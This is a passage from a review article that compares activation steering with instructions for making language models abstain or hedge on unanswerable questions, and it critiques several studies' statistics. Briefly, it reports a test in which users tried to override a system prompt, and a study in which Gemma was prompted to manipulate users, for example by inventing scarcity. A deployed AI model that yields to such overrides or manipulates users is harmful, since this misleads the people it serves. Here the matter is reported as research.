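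3. Scale each feature's direction to length 1, add up the abstention directions and subtract the commitment directions. The result is v.
4. While the model reads the prompt, add αgv to every token at one layer, including the tokens that represent the image. The gate g depends on the abstention features.

The choice of features matters: steering with randomly selected SAE features left scores on the two image tests within half a point of the plain model's. Steering adds about 1% to the time per question.

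The main image experiments use LLaVA 1.6 Mistral 7B, an older open model that takes images and text. The text experiments use Qwen3.5-2B, a newer and much smaller model. The features for the text experiments were extracted from 20,000 solvable and 20,000 unsolvable maths problems. The appendix adds results for Qwen on the image tests.

### The questions and the prompt

The first image test comes from *UNK-VQA*, in which Guo, Jiao and colleagues (2023) made small changes to ordinary questions about photographs. They replaced a noun with a similar one (such as "bridge" with "tunnel"), negated the question, swapped in a similar picture, blanked out the relevant object, or covered it with another part of the picture. At least three people then judged whether each altered question still had an answer. Hasanov and colleagues use a version with four lettered options, one of them "Unanswerable".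 Choosing letters at random would give 25% accuracy on both kinds of question, and therefore an HM of 25.

The second test is MM-UPD, the set of solvable and unsolvable pairs by Miyai, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Unsolvable Problem Detection*. It has three parts:

- **Absent answer (820 questions).** The correct option is missing from the list.
- **Incompatible answers (919 questions).** The options belong to a different question.
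- **Incompatible image (356 questions).** The picture belongs to a different question.

The model answers each question several times with the options in rotated order, and the question counts as correct only if every answer is right. The score is dual accuracy, averaged here over the three parts.

The text questions come from four sets in AbstentionBench. Three contain maths problems, some of which lack the information needed to solve them, and the fourth is MuSiQue.

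For images, the abstention prompt describes the model as a visual question answering assistant. It lists three reasons to abstain: a key object is missing, the question makes no sense, or the answer needs knowledge that isn't in the image. In any of these cases, the model must reply with exactly the word "unanswerable" and must not guess. The text version is the same except that "text" replaces "image".

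This rule lists conditions, but it doesn't tell the model to answer when the picture provides enough evidence, or what to do when the evidence is good but incomplete. The third reason is also very broad, since naming the sport in a photograph takes knowledge that isn't in the photograph, and solving a maths problem takes arithmetic that isn't in the text.

### Results in all four cells

The UNK-VQA and maths rows show HM, and the MM-UPD rows show mean dual accuracy.

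| Model and test | Neither | Prompt | Steering | Both | Gain over the instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA, UNK-VQA | 35.2 | 11.5 | 38.7 | 7.6 | −3.9 |
| LLaVA, MM-UPD | 38.4 | 46.8 | 44.4 | 49.2 | +2.3 |
| Qwen, UNK-VQA | 19.5 | 23.7 | 39.6 | 38.1 | +14.4 |
| Qwen, MM-UPD | 36.8 | 46.3 | 53.8 | 55.6 | +9.3 |
| Qwen, maths | 71.1 | 74.2 | 77.6 | 65.7 | −8.5 |

(The gains on MM-UPD come from the unrounded means.)

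Steering alone beat the plain model in all five rows and the prompt in four. On MuSiQue, steering again beat the prompt, with an HM of 59.9 against 51.6, but the plain model beat both, with 61.1.

The last column depends on how often the model already abstained with the prompt alone. Qwen abstained on only 16% of UNK-VQA's unanswerable questions with the prompt, and adding steering helped a great deal. LLaVA already abstained on 94% of them with the prompt. Steering added only two points, and LLaVA lost a third of its few remaining correct answers. The other three rows fall between these extremes, and steering tended to add less where the prompt alone had produced more abstention.

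Hasanov and colleagues chose the steering settings without the abstention prompt and kept them when they added it, so the two negative gains don't rule out a benefit from adding steering to an instruction. If their search had included a strength of zero, they could have turned steering off for LLaVA on UNK-VQA, and they might have found a lower strength that helped Qwen on maths.

### Steering alone against the prompt on MM-UPD

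The text of *Dr. No* claims that steering improves on both the plain model and the abstention prompt across all three parts of MM-UPD. For LLaVA, the results support this claim on only one part:

| Dual accuracy, LLaVA | Neither | Prompt | Steering | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Absent answer | 24.6 | 37.7 | 30.2 | 39.5 |
| Incompatible answers | 37.2 | 50.5 | 45.5 | 55.5 |
| Incompatible image | 53.4 | 52.3 | 57.6 | 52.5 |
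| Mean | 38.4 | 46.8 | 44.4 | 49.2 |
| 95% interval for the mean | 34.7–39.1 | 45.8–50.4 | 38.4–46.9 | 46.5–51.5 |

The prompt beat steering by 7.5 points when the answer was absent and by 5 points when the options were incompatible, but steering beat the prompt by about 5 points when the image was incompatible. The combined condition beat the prompt on every part but scored slightly below the plain model when the image was incompatible. On Qwen, the claim is true of steering alone.

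The intervals for the prompt and steering overlap, so the prompt's average lead of 2.4 points could be due to chance. The intervals may also contain errors. The prompt's interval is centered on 48.1 and is almost identical to those of two other methods whose mean is 48.1, so it may belong to one of them. Steering's interval is nearly twice as wide as the others.

The combination's confidence interval also overlaps with that of the prompt alone, but the two runs answered the same questions, so the overlap is a poor guide to whether they differ. At this sample size, the 2.3-point gain would be distinguishable from zero if the runs disagreed on fewer than about a quarter of the questions. They probably disagreed on fewer than that, since they share a prompt and had similar accuracies. Most of the gain came from incompatible answers, and the gain on incompatible images was only 0.2 points.

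Steering did surprisingly little for absent answers, given that a quarter of the unanswerable mining questions had their correct option removed. Hasanov and colleagues suggest that the features mainly detect mismatches between the image, question and options. When only the right option is missing, the image and question still fit together and point to an answer. The filtering in step 1 may also have contributed, because if the model rarely detects a missing option, few such examples would remain to mine.

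The labels in the appendix leave some doubt about which runs included the abstention prompt. One table, which varies the steering strength on MM-UPD, is labeled as using the prompt, but its row for α = 2 exactly matches the run without it. The label is probably wrong, since the scores approach those of the plain model as α falls. In a test of how much the results vary between mining runs, the mean dual accuracy is 49.1, which matches the combined condition, not steering alone.

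### How much of the UNK-VQA gain comes from better judgement

On UNK-VQA, LLaVA's HM is 38.7 with steering and 11.5 with the prompt. The prompted model abstained on nearly everything, so this gap doesn't show that steering is decisively better. A fairer test would compare the methods at about the same accuracy on answerable questions.

The simplest reference point is random abstention. Suppose a model gets a% of answerable questions and b% of unanswerable ones right, and we replace a random share r of its replies with "Unanswerable". Its new accuracies are

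a′ = a(1 − r)

b′ = b + (100 − b)r

This uses no information about the question, but it can raise the HM of a model that abstains too rarely. We can also apply the prompt or a logit bias to a random share of the questions and leave the rest neutral. Hasanov and colleagues tested several sizes of bias on the abstention option. The best for UNK-VQA was 2.0, with accuracies of 29.4% and 53.8% and an HM of 38.0. The three middle rows below are calculated from their results.

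| LLaVA on UNK-VQA | Answerable | Unanswerable | HM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain model | 37.5% | 33.2% | 35.2 |
| Random abstention on 16% of questions | 31.5% | 43.9% | 36.7 |
| Prompt on 20% of questions | 31.2% | 45.3% | 37.0 |
| Logit bias of 2.0 on 74% of questions | 31.5% | 48.4% | 38.2 |
| Steering, α = 5 | 31.5% | 50.3% | 38.7 |

Steering still does better, but its lead over the prompt shrinks from 27 points to less than 2, and its lead over the logit bias is only half a point. At a higher strength (α = 7), the difference almost disappears, with steering reaching accuracies of 29.5% and 54.4%, compared with 29.4% and 53.8% for the logit bias.

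These small leads may be within the margin of error. The published 95% interval for steering runs from 38.0 to 39.5, which includes the logit bias's score. That interval also seems too narrow, because the UNK-VQA test split has about 2,000 questions and sampling error alone should give at least 2 points on either side. An interval for the difference between two methods could be narrower, because they answered the same questions, but Hasanov and colleagues give intervals only for each method separately.

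Random abstention explains even more of the result on Qwen. The plain model got 43.4% of answerable and 12.6% of unanswerable questions right, for an HM of 19.5. If it abstained at random on a third of the questions, its HM would be 34.2. Steering scored 39.6, which is 20 points above the plain model, but random abstention would gain about 15 of those points. The other 5 require judgement about which questions to decline, so they are better evidence for steering than the LLaVA results.

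The gain over the instruction alone shrinks in the same way. The instructed Qwen had an HM of 23.7, and random abstention on 30% of questions would raise it to 34.9. Adding steering to the instruction raised it to 38.1, so about 3 of the 14 points gained are beyond what random abstention would give.

### Whether the prompt had a fair chance

For LLaVA, Hasanov and colleagues used a grid of 216 combinations of steering settings but only one fixed prompt. The grid covered three layers, three feature counts, four strengths, three ways of combining the directions, and the gate on or off. They chose the steering settings separately for each image test, ending with α = 5 at layer 24 for UNK-VQA and α = 2 at layer 16 for MM-UPD.

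Steering strength (α) mattered more on MM-UPD than on UNK-VQA. On UNK-VQA, every strength from 3 to 7 gave an HM between 38.2 and 38.7. On MM-UPD, raising α from 2 to 5 reduced mean dual accuracy from 44.4 to 38.9, barely above the plain model.

The comparison also favoured steering over the logit bias, because steering's strength was validated separately for each test, while the main results use a bias of 1.0 on both. In the appendix, a bias of 2.0 raises the HM on UNK-VQA from 36.3 to 38.0, and a bias of 4.0 raises the mean dual accuracy on MM-UPD from 40.2 to 41.4. Picking the best values after seeing the test results overestimates how well the bias would do, but it should have been validated for each test, as steering was.

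The UNK-VQA question tells the model to reply with only a letter, while the abstention prompt asks for the word "unanswerable". The scorer accepts either, but the conflict can still affect the model's decision. "Unanswerable" is also the text of one of the four options on UNK-VQA, so the prompt names that option and tells the model when to pick it, but doesn't similarly encourage it to pick the others. On MM-UPD, the abstention options have different wording, such as "None of the above". This might partly explain why LLaVA abstained so much more indiscriminately on UNK-VQA.

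The wording of the option alone may have a large effect. In another test, Hasanov and colleagues replaced "Unanswerable" with "The image does not provide enough information". The plain model then got 32.9% of answerable and 46.1% of unanswerable questions right, while the steered model got 25.6% and 63.0%. Those accuracies imply HMs of 38.4 and 36.4, but the paper lists 34.8 and 38.4, so at least some of the figures must be wrong. If the accuracies are right, rewording one option helped the plain model almost as much as steering had, and adding steering to the new wording lowered the HM.

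**Better-matched instructions.** Both image datasets came with instructions that fit their answer formats. On MM-UPD, Miyai and colleagues told models to answer "F. None of the above" if all the options were wrong, with a similar line for incompatible images. For LLaVA-NeXT-13B, a larger model from the same family as LLaVA 1.6 Mistral 7B, mean dual accuracy was 26.5 with the plain question, 28.6 with an abstention option added, and 50.3 with the instruction. The instruction doesn't help every model, since CogVLM's dual accuracy on absent answers was 39.3 with the added option and only 3.8 with the instruction. But a prompt that names the right letter is an obvious baseline for LLaVA, and the steering comparison should have included it.

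Guo and colleagues used a gentler instruction with the same LLaVA 1.6 Mistral 7B. They asked for a single word or phrase and told the model to reply "Unanswerable" if it felt it couldn't answer. Before any further training, the model got 49.3% of free-text questions right. That figure combines answerable and unanswerable questions, so we can't calculate the HM from it, and a model that always abstained would also get every unanswerable question right. Still, a gentler instruction in a matching format was available.

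In the text experiments on maths and MuSiQue, steering by default used the same system prompt that Hasanov and colleagues had used to calibrate the gate. The combined runs replaced that prompt with the abstention prompt. This mismatch may have opened the gate too far and caused Qwen to lose many of its correct answers on maths.

The comparison between steering alone and the plain model may have a related problem. If the plain runs didn't also use the calibration prompt, some of the difference attributed to steering could come from that prompt. This would matter because steering alone has its clearest advantage in maths, where it beat the instruction on both answerable problems (69.2% against 67.5%) and unanswerable ones (88.2% against 82.4%). The scoring also excludes replies that the judge couldn't classify, so a method that produced more garbled text could look better than it was.

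A developer can also withhold any answer to which the model assigns a low probability. This filter needs no vector or instruction, only a threshold, which Hasanov and colleagues set on validation questions. On MM-UPD, it gave LLaVA a mean dual accuracy of 48.1, compared with 44.4 for steering alone. For Qwen, a filter based on how widely the model spread its probabilities reached 55.7, about the same as steering and the prompt together. Steering beat the best filter by only 1.3 to 1.5 points on UNK-VQA and on the maths average, and a filter did better than steering on one of the three maths sets.

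### Whether prompting is only a coarse push

Hasanov and colleagues see the prompt as a coarse global control that makes the model more cautious about every question, and steering as a more local change to the features involved in abstaining. They accept that the prompt raises average dual accuracy on MM-UPD but attribute the gain to a broad shift towards caution.

One way to test this is to compare the share of the plain model's correct answers that each method lost with the share of the plain model's failures on unanswerable questions that it fixed. The table shows both shares as net changes, calculated from the published accuracies. Random abstention would make the two shares equal.

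| Test | Prompt: lost | Prompt: repaired | Steering: lost | Steering: repaired |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA, UNK-VQA | 84% | 91% | 16% | 26% |
| LLaVA, absent answer | 7% | 35% | 1% | 13% |
| LLaVA, incompatible answers | 6% | 63% | 1% | 35% |
| LLaVA, incompatible image | 17% | 87% | 2% | 30% |
| Qwen, UNK-VQA | 1% | 4% | 25% | 44% |
| Qwen, absent answer | 0% | 6% | 7% | 45% |
| Qwen, incompatible answers | 0% | 50% | 2% | 61% |
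| Qwen, incompatible image | 1% | 34% | 1% | 53% |
| Qwen, maths | 5% | 39% | 3% | 59% |

The first row fits their description well. On UNK-VQA, the prompt made LLaVA abstain on questions it had answered correctly almost as often as on those it had answered wrongly. The results on incompatible images give the description weaker support. The prompt's list of reasons fits this part of MM-UPD best, yet LLaVA's dual accuracy fell by 1.1 points there while rising by 13 points on each of the other two parts. The wording seems to have made LLaVA more likely to abstain in general, not specifically in the cases the prompt describes.

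The other rows don't look like an indiscriminate push toward abstention. With incompatible answers, the prompt fixed half of Qwen's failures and lost almost no correct answers. Dual accuracy rose from 41.4 to 55.6, which random abstention could hardly have achieved, because Qwen would also have abstained on the solvable question in many pairs. On UNK-VQA, the prompt had little effect on Qwen's answers to either kind of question.

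(The losses on MM-UPD are approximate. With the prompt, LLaVA got 63.0% of solvable and 97.1% of unsolvable questions right in the incompatible-image part, so it must have got at least 60.1% of pairs right. The published dual accuracy is 52.3%. The rule about rotated options may apply to the dual score and not to the separate ones.)

A prompt can still be a global push in a weaker sense if it mainly shifts the threshold for abstaining. Most of the replies it changes may then be to unanswerable questions that were already close to that threshold. Most of the results for both the prompt and steering are compatible with this. Raising α on UNK-VQA steadily produced more abstentions and fewer correct answers, and a logit bias came close to the same result. The gate makes steering selective by design, but these scores don't show how much of the benefit comes from the gate.

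An experimenter could test this with the logit bias that Hasanov and colleagues used, though they applied it only to the plain model and always to increase abstention. A negative bias on "Unanswerable" would make the instructed LLaVA less likely to abstain, without changing whatever the instruction had taught it about which questions to decline. If its accuracy on answerable questions rose to 31.5% and it still abstained on 50% of unanswerable ones, the prompt would match steering on UNK-VQA. If it abstained on only 44% at that accuracy, as random abstention would, the prompt would have made the model abstain more often without improving its choice of which questions to decline.

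## Studies of hedging and "I don't know" answers

*Dr. No* and SELECT each compare an instruction with a steering vector on the same test. Most other studies of steering for doubt or abstention had other aims, such as finding what makes a model abstain or reducing its false answers. Of the six studies below, two compare steering with an instruction, one keeps a cautious instruction in every steered run, and three compare steering with the plain model, random vectors or further training.

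### Two wins over a short instruction

The result that most favours steering comes from a personal blog. Mitra (2025), in *Why Steering Vectors Beat Prompting (And When They Don't)*, built a mean-difference vector for expressing uncertainty and compared it with a sentence telling the model to "express uncertainty when you don't know something". Half of the test used hard or unknowable questions, and the other half used simple facts, such as the capital of France. On Mistral-7B, the results were:

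| Condition | Doubt on hard questions | Confidence on facts | HM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain model | 45% | 100% | 62 |
| Instruction | 95% | 0% | 0 |
| Steering, α = 0.5 | 65% | 100% | 79 |

These rates measure hedging, not abstention. In Mitra's example of a bad reply under the instruction, the model says that the capital of France may be Paris but that it isn't certain. The doubt is needless, but the user still gets the right answer. The table doesn't show how often either method made the model withhold an answer.

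The test was probably small. Mitra doesn't give the number of questions, but every rate in the main comparisons is a multiple of 5%, which would fit 20 questions of each kind. In a later test that combined two vectors, every rate is a multiple of 25%, which would fit four. If there were 20 hard questions, steering raised the number of doubtful replies from 9 to 13. Even if those 13 included all nine questions on which the plain model expressed doubt, an exact McNemar test would give p ≈ 0.13. With the instruction, the score on factual questions fell from 100% to 0%, which is far too large a drop to be chance, so the instruction did undermine this model's confidence. The evidence that the vector improved anything is much weaker.

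The two baselines also differ. In the test of combined vectors, the model hedged on 100% of uncertain questions without steering. Adding the uncertainty vector at a strength of 0.5 lowered this to 75%, although the same strength increased hedging in the other table. Mitra may have used different questions or another of the study's three models, but doesn't explain the difference.

Mitra concludes that steering preserves a model's ability to tell contexts apart and that prompting doesn't. Testing a one-sentence instruction on one model can't support so general a claim. The instruction told the model when to express doubt but didn't tell it to answer plainly when it knew the answer. A similar one-sided rule made Llama 3 8B abstain on nearly everything in Zong and colleagues' experiment. Mitra describes the effects of several steering strengths and layers but gives only one wording for the instruction.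 An obvious alternative would have been "State facts you know without hedging. Express doubt only when you are unsure."

The instruction did outperform steering in one of Mitra's comparisons. When users tried to override the system prompt, the plain model resisted 25% of the time, the instructed model 65% and the steered model 10%. Mitra suggests that vectors are better at changing the style of a reply than at changing behaviour that depends on reasoning about the conversation. If so, steering that works for hedging may not work for a task such as checking whether a passage contains the answer.

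In *But what is your honest answer?*, Eshuijs, Chaudhury and colleagues (2025) also found that steering beat an instruction, but on a task far from abstention. A language model judged whether replies from Gemma 2 2B were manipulative. Some replies came from direct questions and others from prompts that told Gemma to manipulate the user, for example by inventing scarcity. To help the judge, they showed it a second reply from Gemma as a reference, which they produced in several ways. The AUC here is the chance that the judge scores a manipulative reply as more manipulative than an ordinary one.

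| Reference reply shown to the judge | AUC |
|---|---|
| None | 0.846 |
| A fresh sample from the same model | 0.778 |
| A reply to the prompt plus "Please be objective and honest in your response." | 0.876 |
| A steered reply | 0.911 |

Steering beat the honesty sentence by 0.035, which is about two standard errors with 360 pairs of replies. The true uncertainty is probably smaller because the judge, a full-size GPT-4.1, judged the same replies in both conditions, so the lead is probably real for this judge. The smallest GPT-4.1 model did worse when it saw a steered reply than when it saw none.

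But the experiment had no unanswerable questions, so we can't calculate U or O from it. It also didn't compare the steered and instructed replies as answers for a user. The steered replies served only as a reference for the judge, and Eshuijs and colleagues argue that steering is better suited to this role than to live replies, where it would have to work on every input. Human annotators rated some steered replies and found them much more correct than the manipulative ones, but didn't rate the instructed replies.

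The instruction also had the harder task. In the manipulative half of the test, it came after a prompt that told the model to manipulate, so the model received two conflicting orders. The researchers had optimised the vector on an example of this conflict, to make the honest reply more likely despite the prompt, but they hadn't optimised the instruction. They also warn that the vector may partly encode hedging and disclaimers, in which case some of the judge's improvement could come from a contrast in style.

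### Pushing only where the model seems unsure

Ji, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Calibrating Verbal Uncertainty as a Linear Feature to Reduce Hallucinations*, use a kind of gate. They measure the model's uncertainty about each question and steer only when its words don't reflect it:

1. Ask the model the same question ten times and group the answers by meaning. The entropy of the groups is the semantic uncertainty. It is 0 if all ten answers mean the same thing and ln 10 ≈ 2.3 if they all differ.
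2. Have a second model read the replies and score how much doubt they express, from 0 to 1. This is the verbal uncertainty.
3. Use both measures to flag answers that are likely to be false.
4. Steer the flagged answers with a strength that depends on the gap between the two measures:

   α = s − w, limited to between 0 and a fixed maximum

Here s is the semantic uncertainty rescaled from 0 to 1, and w is the verbal uncertainty. Steering pushes the model strongly towards doubt on a question with s = 0.9 and w = 0.2, but not at all on one with s = 0.2 and w = 0.3.

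Ji and colleagues tested this on TriviaQA, NQ-Open and PopQA, three sets of short factual questions that all have answers. The table shows shares of all questions before and after steering, averaged over the three sets.

| Model | Confident wrong answers | All wrong answers | Right answers | Abstentions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 32.4% → 22.3% | 32.4% → 25.7% | 48.5% → 46.4% | 19.1% → 27.9% |
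| Mistral 7B | 46.9% → 29.1% | 46.9% → 35.4% | 45.3% → 43.4% | 7.8% → 21.2% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 48.1% → 34.6% | 48.1% → 43.1% | 35.7% → 34.9% | 16.2% → 22.1% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 29.7% → 23.5% | 29.7% → 27.0% | 64.1% → 62.9% | 6.1% → 10.1% |

After steering, the difference between the first two columns is the share of wrong answers that the model hedged. On Mistral, confident errors fell by 17.8 points, of which 11.5 came from fewer wrong answers and 6.3 from hedging. On Qwen, most of the fall came from hedging.

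The method chose its targets well. On Llama 3.1 8B, wrong answers fell by 21% and right answers by only 4%, whereas random abstention would have reduced both by the same percentage. Much of the credit for this belongs to the detector, which decides where to steer. When Ji and colleagues kept the detector but replaced the vector with a random one, confident errors on Llama still fell:

| Confident wrong answers, Llama 3.1 8B | TriviaQA | NQ-Open | PopQA |
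|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 23.3% | 40.2% | 33.7% |
| Random vector | 20.1% | 35.2% | 28.8% |
| Vector from TriviaQA | 19.0% | 26.2% | 22.4% |
| Vector from the same dataset | 19.0% | 26.2% | 21.6% |

The random vector achieved about three-quarters of the improvement on TriviaQA but less than half on NQ-Open and PopQA, so the direction clearly mattered on those two datasets. The TriviaQA vector worked nearly as well on them as vectors built for them. This is good evidence of transfer to new subjects, though all three datasets use short factual questions.

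To build the vector, Ji and colleagues told the model to answer in one sentence and to hedge if and only if it was uncertain. They then subtracted the average activation for the questions with the most confident replies from the average for those with the most doubtful ones. Their main results don't compare the steered model with an unsteered model given this prompt. They present not needing an extra system prompt as an advantage of their method, but a prompt takes less compute than ten samples per question, so steering would be worth the extra compute only if the prompt performed much worse.

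A fair instruction baseline could also use the detector. When the detector flags an answer as likely false, the developer could ask the model again with the added line "You may be wrong about this. Express your doubt, or say that you don't know." If that worked as well as steering, the benefit would come from knowing which answers to distrust, and the vector would be one of several ways to act on that knowledge. The developer could also withhold every flagged answer without asking the model again.

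The detector can run without repeated sampling, but steering then reduces confident errors less. Ji and colleagues trained probes, which are small linear models, to predict both kinds of uncertainty from the activations at the end of the question. On Llama 3.1 8B, the average rate of confident errors was about 27% with the probes, compared with 22% with sampling and 32% without steering.

**Training the push into the model.** Yang, Qiu and colleagues (2025) remove the need to steer at run time. Their method, CASAL, changes the model's weights, so it isn't activation steering in the sense used elsewhere in this article, but it starts from the same kind of vector. They ask the model each training question ten times and label the question "known" if at least seven answers are right and "unknown" if at least seven are wrong. They drop the questions in between. At one layer, they calculate the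 usual mean-difference vector v, here the unknown mean minus the known one, and set a target for each activation:

- h + αv for an unknown question
- h − αv for a known question

They then train part of that layer to produce the targets. This widens the gap between the two kinds of question, which a fixed vector can't do. In the earlier example of Lavi and colleagues' detector, adding the same amount to both scores left the gap at 0.8. Adding 0.5 to the unanswerable question's score and subtracting 0.5 from the answerable one's would widen it to 1.8. CASAL needs labels to do this in training, but afterwards the model has to recognise unknown questions without them.

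The comparison methods were all forms of training. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains the model on example replies, and direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains it on pairs of better and worse replies. The table shows results on questions from outside the training sets. O is the share of known questions the model refused to answer, and U is the share of unknown questions it did not answer wrongly, which may include a few correct guesses.

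| Method | PopQA: U | O | d′ | TriviaQA web questions: U | O | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain model | 25.7% | 18.2% | 0.25 | 49.3% | 7.9% | 1.39 |
| SFT | 76.0% | 20.9% | 1.52 | 64.6% | 15.1% | 1.41 |
| DPO | 75.1% | 19.2% | 1.55 | 66.2% | 16.3% | 1.40 |
| CASAL | 76.6% | 19.1% | 1.60 | 67.6% | 11.7% | 1.65 |

On PopQA, CASAL raised U by about 51 points and O by less than one, so the model became much better at identifying questions it couldn't answer. Ordinary fine-tuning achieved almost the same result. CASAL's clearer advantage is that it needs less training data. With 640 examples, it matched or beat the other methods' results with 12,800. However, it also lowered accuracy on PopQA's known questions from 91% to 84%.

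Yang, Qiu and colleagues also compared CASAL with contrastive activation addition, the run-time method that Panickssery and colleagues used. The two methods performed similarly on unknown questions, but the run-time method, which had no gate, lost accuracy on known ones.

The most striking result is on EntityQA, where CASAL, after training on TriviaQA, reportedly cut wrong answers to unknown questions from 50.74% to 11.72%. The size of the improvement is uncertain because the baseline may be a copying error. The plain model's error rate and its accuracy on known questions (95.82%) are identical to those listed for TriviaQA's web questions, and a different table puts its accuracy on EntityQA at 88.59%. CASAL still made fewer errors and over-abstained less than SFT and DPO on this test.

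None of the main comparisons includes an instruction to abstain. The plain model's U on PopQA is only 26%, so an instruction could raise it considerably. Zong and colleagues' long prompt brought Llama 3 8B Instruct to U = 68.5% and O = 19.5% on PopQA without any training, which gives a d′ of about 1.3. This comparison is loose because CASAL's figures leave out questions the model gets right about half the time, which are the hardest to sort. Still, it suggests that an instruction might have closed much of the gap between the plain model and CASAL.

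### Causes inside the model

Some experiments steer a model in order to learn how it decides to abstain. Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, tested whether models use their own confidence to decide whether to abstain. They gave Gemma 3 27B factual questions with four options and a fifth choice, "5", for abstaining. In the prompt, they warned the model that some questions might have no correct option, although every question had one. They also told it to choose 5 if no option was clearly right, and that it was better to be safe than sorry.

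To build the vector, they took 50 questions that the model had answered correctly. In half of them, the model gave its chosen option a much higher probability than option 5, and in the other half the two probabilities were close. Subtracting the second half's mean activation from the first half's gave a high-confidence vector, and reversing its sign gave a low-confidence one. They steered with a vector no more than 6% of the activation's length, whereas Ferrando and colleagues' unknown-entity feature had to be added at about twice the activation's length.

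On 500 new questions, abstention ranged from 66.5% with the strongest push towards low confidence to 7.0% with the strongest push towards high confidence. Without steering, it was 28.2%. These figures average over 11 layers, so they don't depend on picking the best one. Combining them with the accuracy of the answers gives the share of all questions that the model got right and wrong:

| Outcome | Low-confidence steering | High-confidence steering |
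|---|---|---|
| Abstained | 66.5% | 7.0% |
| Right | 19.8% | 49.9% |
| Wrong | 13.7% | 43.1% |

Steering Gemma from high to low confidence reduced wrong answers by 68% and right answers by 60%. The vector controlled how often the model abstained, but it was only slightly better than chance at removing wrong answers rather than right ones. One reason is that Gemma's confidence was a poor guide to begin with. Kumaran and colleagues found that it separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUC of only 0.62.

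An instruction can have a similarly broad effect. When GPT-4o had to answer, it got 63.7% of the questions right and 36.3% wrong. With option 5 and the cautious instruction, it got 30.0% right and 13.4% wrong, so right answers fell by 53% and wrong ones by 63%. Because the models differ, we can't tell from these figures which method is better, but neither was very selective.

Kumaran and colleagues attribute 67% of the steering effect to a shift of confidence from option 5 to the real options, and 26% to a change in how the model turns confidence into a decision. The 67% figure is less informative than it looks, because Gemma always chose its most probable option and so abstained exactly when option 5 had the highest probability. Measuring how far probability moves between option 5 and the best real option is therefore very close to measuring abstention itself. The steering result is still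 good evidence that this direction affects abstention, whatever share of the effect we assign to confidence.

Every steered run included the cautious instruction, so the study shows what this vector adds to that instruction, which is a wide range of abstention rates. But a different instruction might produce the same range on its own. In a later phase, Kumaran and colleagues told models to abstain when their confidence was below a stated threshold. With the first wording, Gemma abstained on less than 5% of questions at most thresholds. They then had another model write 20 paraphrases. With the threshold at 100%, 13 of these produced more than 80% abstention, and the best produced 100%.

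Asking could therefore make Gemma abstain at least as often as the vector did, provided that someone tried more than one wording. The experimenters chose the paraphrase by how often the model abstained, not by whether it abstained on the right questions, and they didn't compare it with steering on a common score.

Che and Li most clearly distinguish controlling abstention from explaining it. They first repeated Ferrando and colleagues' experiment with the unknown-entity feature on Gemma 2 2B, using 400 new questions about entities the model didn't know. Steering raised the number of abstentions from 132 to 316. The model switched from answering to abstaining on 197 questions and from abstaining to answering on 13. These counts come from a strict judge that counted hedged answers as answers. Under the original phrase-matching rule, there would have been 369 abstentions with steering.

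They then tested whether the model relies on the feature without steering. On another 400 questions, they set the feature at the entity's last token to a value near the top of its normal range. Abstentions rose from 148 to 154, a change small enough to be due to chance. Setting the feature to the far higher value that the original steering produces raised abstentions to 196. To check that the test could detect a direction that works within its normal range, they set a separate refusal direction to a normal value, and refusals rose by 29 points.

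Che and Li also paired questions about known and unknown entities. They copied the value from the unknown question into the known one, which they called installation, and did the reverse, which they called removal. The table shows how much of the natural difference in abstention each accounted for.

| What they swapped | Installation | Removal |
|---|---|---|
| Unknown-entity feature, Gemma 2 2B | 12% | 7% |
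| Mean-difference direction, Gemma 2 2B | 27% | 61% |
| Mean-difference direction, Llama 3.1 8B | 89% | 7% |

On Llama, inserting the value of a single direction was almost enough to make the model treat a known entity as unknown. But removing that value from questions about unknown entities barely reduced abstention, perhaps because the network also held the same information elsewhere. On Gemma, removing the value had a larger effect than inserting it. The figures for the unknown-entity feature are too uncertain to distinguish from zero.

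None of this shows that steering works better than asking the model to abstain. Che and Li's steering test didn't include an instruction to abstain or any known entities, so we don't know whether an instruction would have added more or fewer abstentions than the vector's 184, or how many good answers either method would have prevented.

A strong causal effect can be bad for a developer. Installation on Llama raised abstention by about 40 percentage points on questions about entities the model knew, which is mostly over-abstention. Conversely, a developer could find the unknown-entity feature useful at high strength, even though the model seems to use it little in normal operation.

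### The studies side by side

The table also includes four studies from earlier sections that used an instruction to abstain. "Matched settings" covers the prompts and the tuning effort.

| Study | Instruction | Held-out test | Matched settings | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mitra | One sentence about expressing uncertainty | Not described | No sign of equal tuning | Steering beat a poor instruction on hedging, probably on very few questions |
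| Eshuijs and colleagues | One general sentence about honesty | Yes, new questions and kinds of manipulation | No, they optimised only the vector | Steering helped a judge more, with little bearing on abstention |
| Ji and colleagues | A hedging prompt, used to build the vector | Yes, including other datasets | No instructed model in the main results | Fewer confident errors than the plain model; advantage over asking unknown |
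| Yang, Qiu and colleagues | None in the main comparisons | Yes, including another dataset | Compared mainly with other training methods | Better judgement than the plain model; advantage over asking unknown |
| Kumaran and colleagues | A cautious prompt in every steered run | New questions from the same dataset | Same prompt with and without steering | Steering changed how often the model abstained, with little gain in selectivity |
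| Che and Li | None in the steering test | New questions about the same kinds of entity | Same prompt with and without steering | Strong control over abstention; over-abstention not measured |
| Hasanov and colleagues | One detailed prompt | Yes, other datasets | No, they tuned only steering | Adding steering to the prompt helped in three of five comparisons |
| Vasisht and colleagues | Two prompts for declining a topic | Partly, since tuning used similar boundary cases | No, they tuned only steering | Steering led on two of four models and roughly tied on the others |
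| Lavi and colleagues | A conditional rule in every steered run | Validation questions from the same datasets | Same prompt, but no search for a useful strength | A strong push made the model abstain on nearly everything |
| Pramono and colleagues | A rule for insufficient evidence | Yes, other datasets | Same prompts, but no tuning for accuracy | Steering transferred, but the main results omit the most useful combination |

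## Why an instruction and a vector can behave differently

An instruction and a steering vector both make a model abstain by changing its activations. An ungated vector adds the same numbers for every question, while the changes an instruction causes can vary with the question and from token to token. This difference could explain some of the published results, though it doesn't always give the instruction an advantage.

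### Prompting as a kind of steering

Heyman and Vandeputte (2026), in *Steer Like the LLM*, measured what a prompt does to a model's activations. They took a reply that the model had written under an instruction and ran the same text through the model twice, with and without the instruction. At a given layer, token i of the reply then has two activations, and the difference is what the instruction added:

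Δᵢ = hᵢ (with the instruction) − hᵢ (without it)

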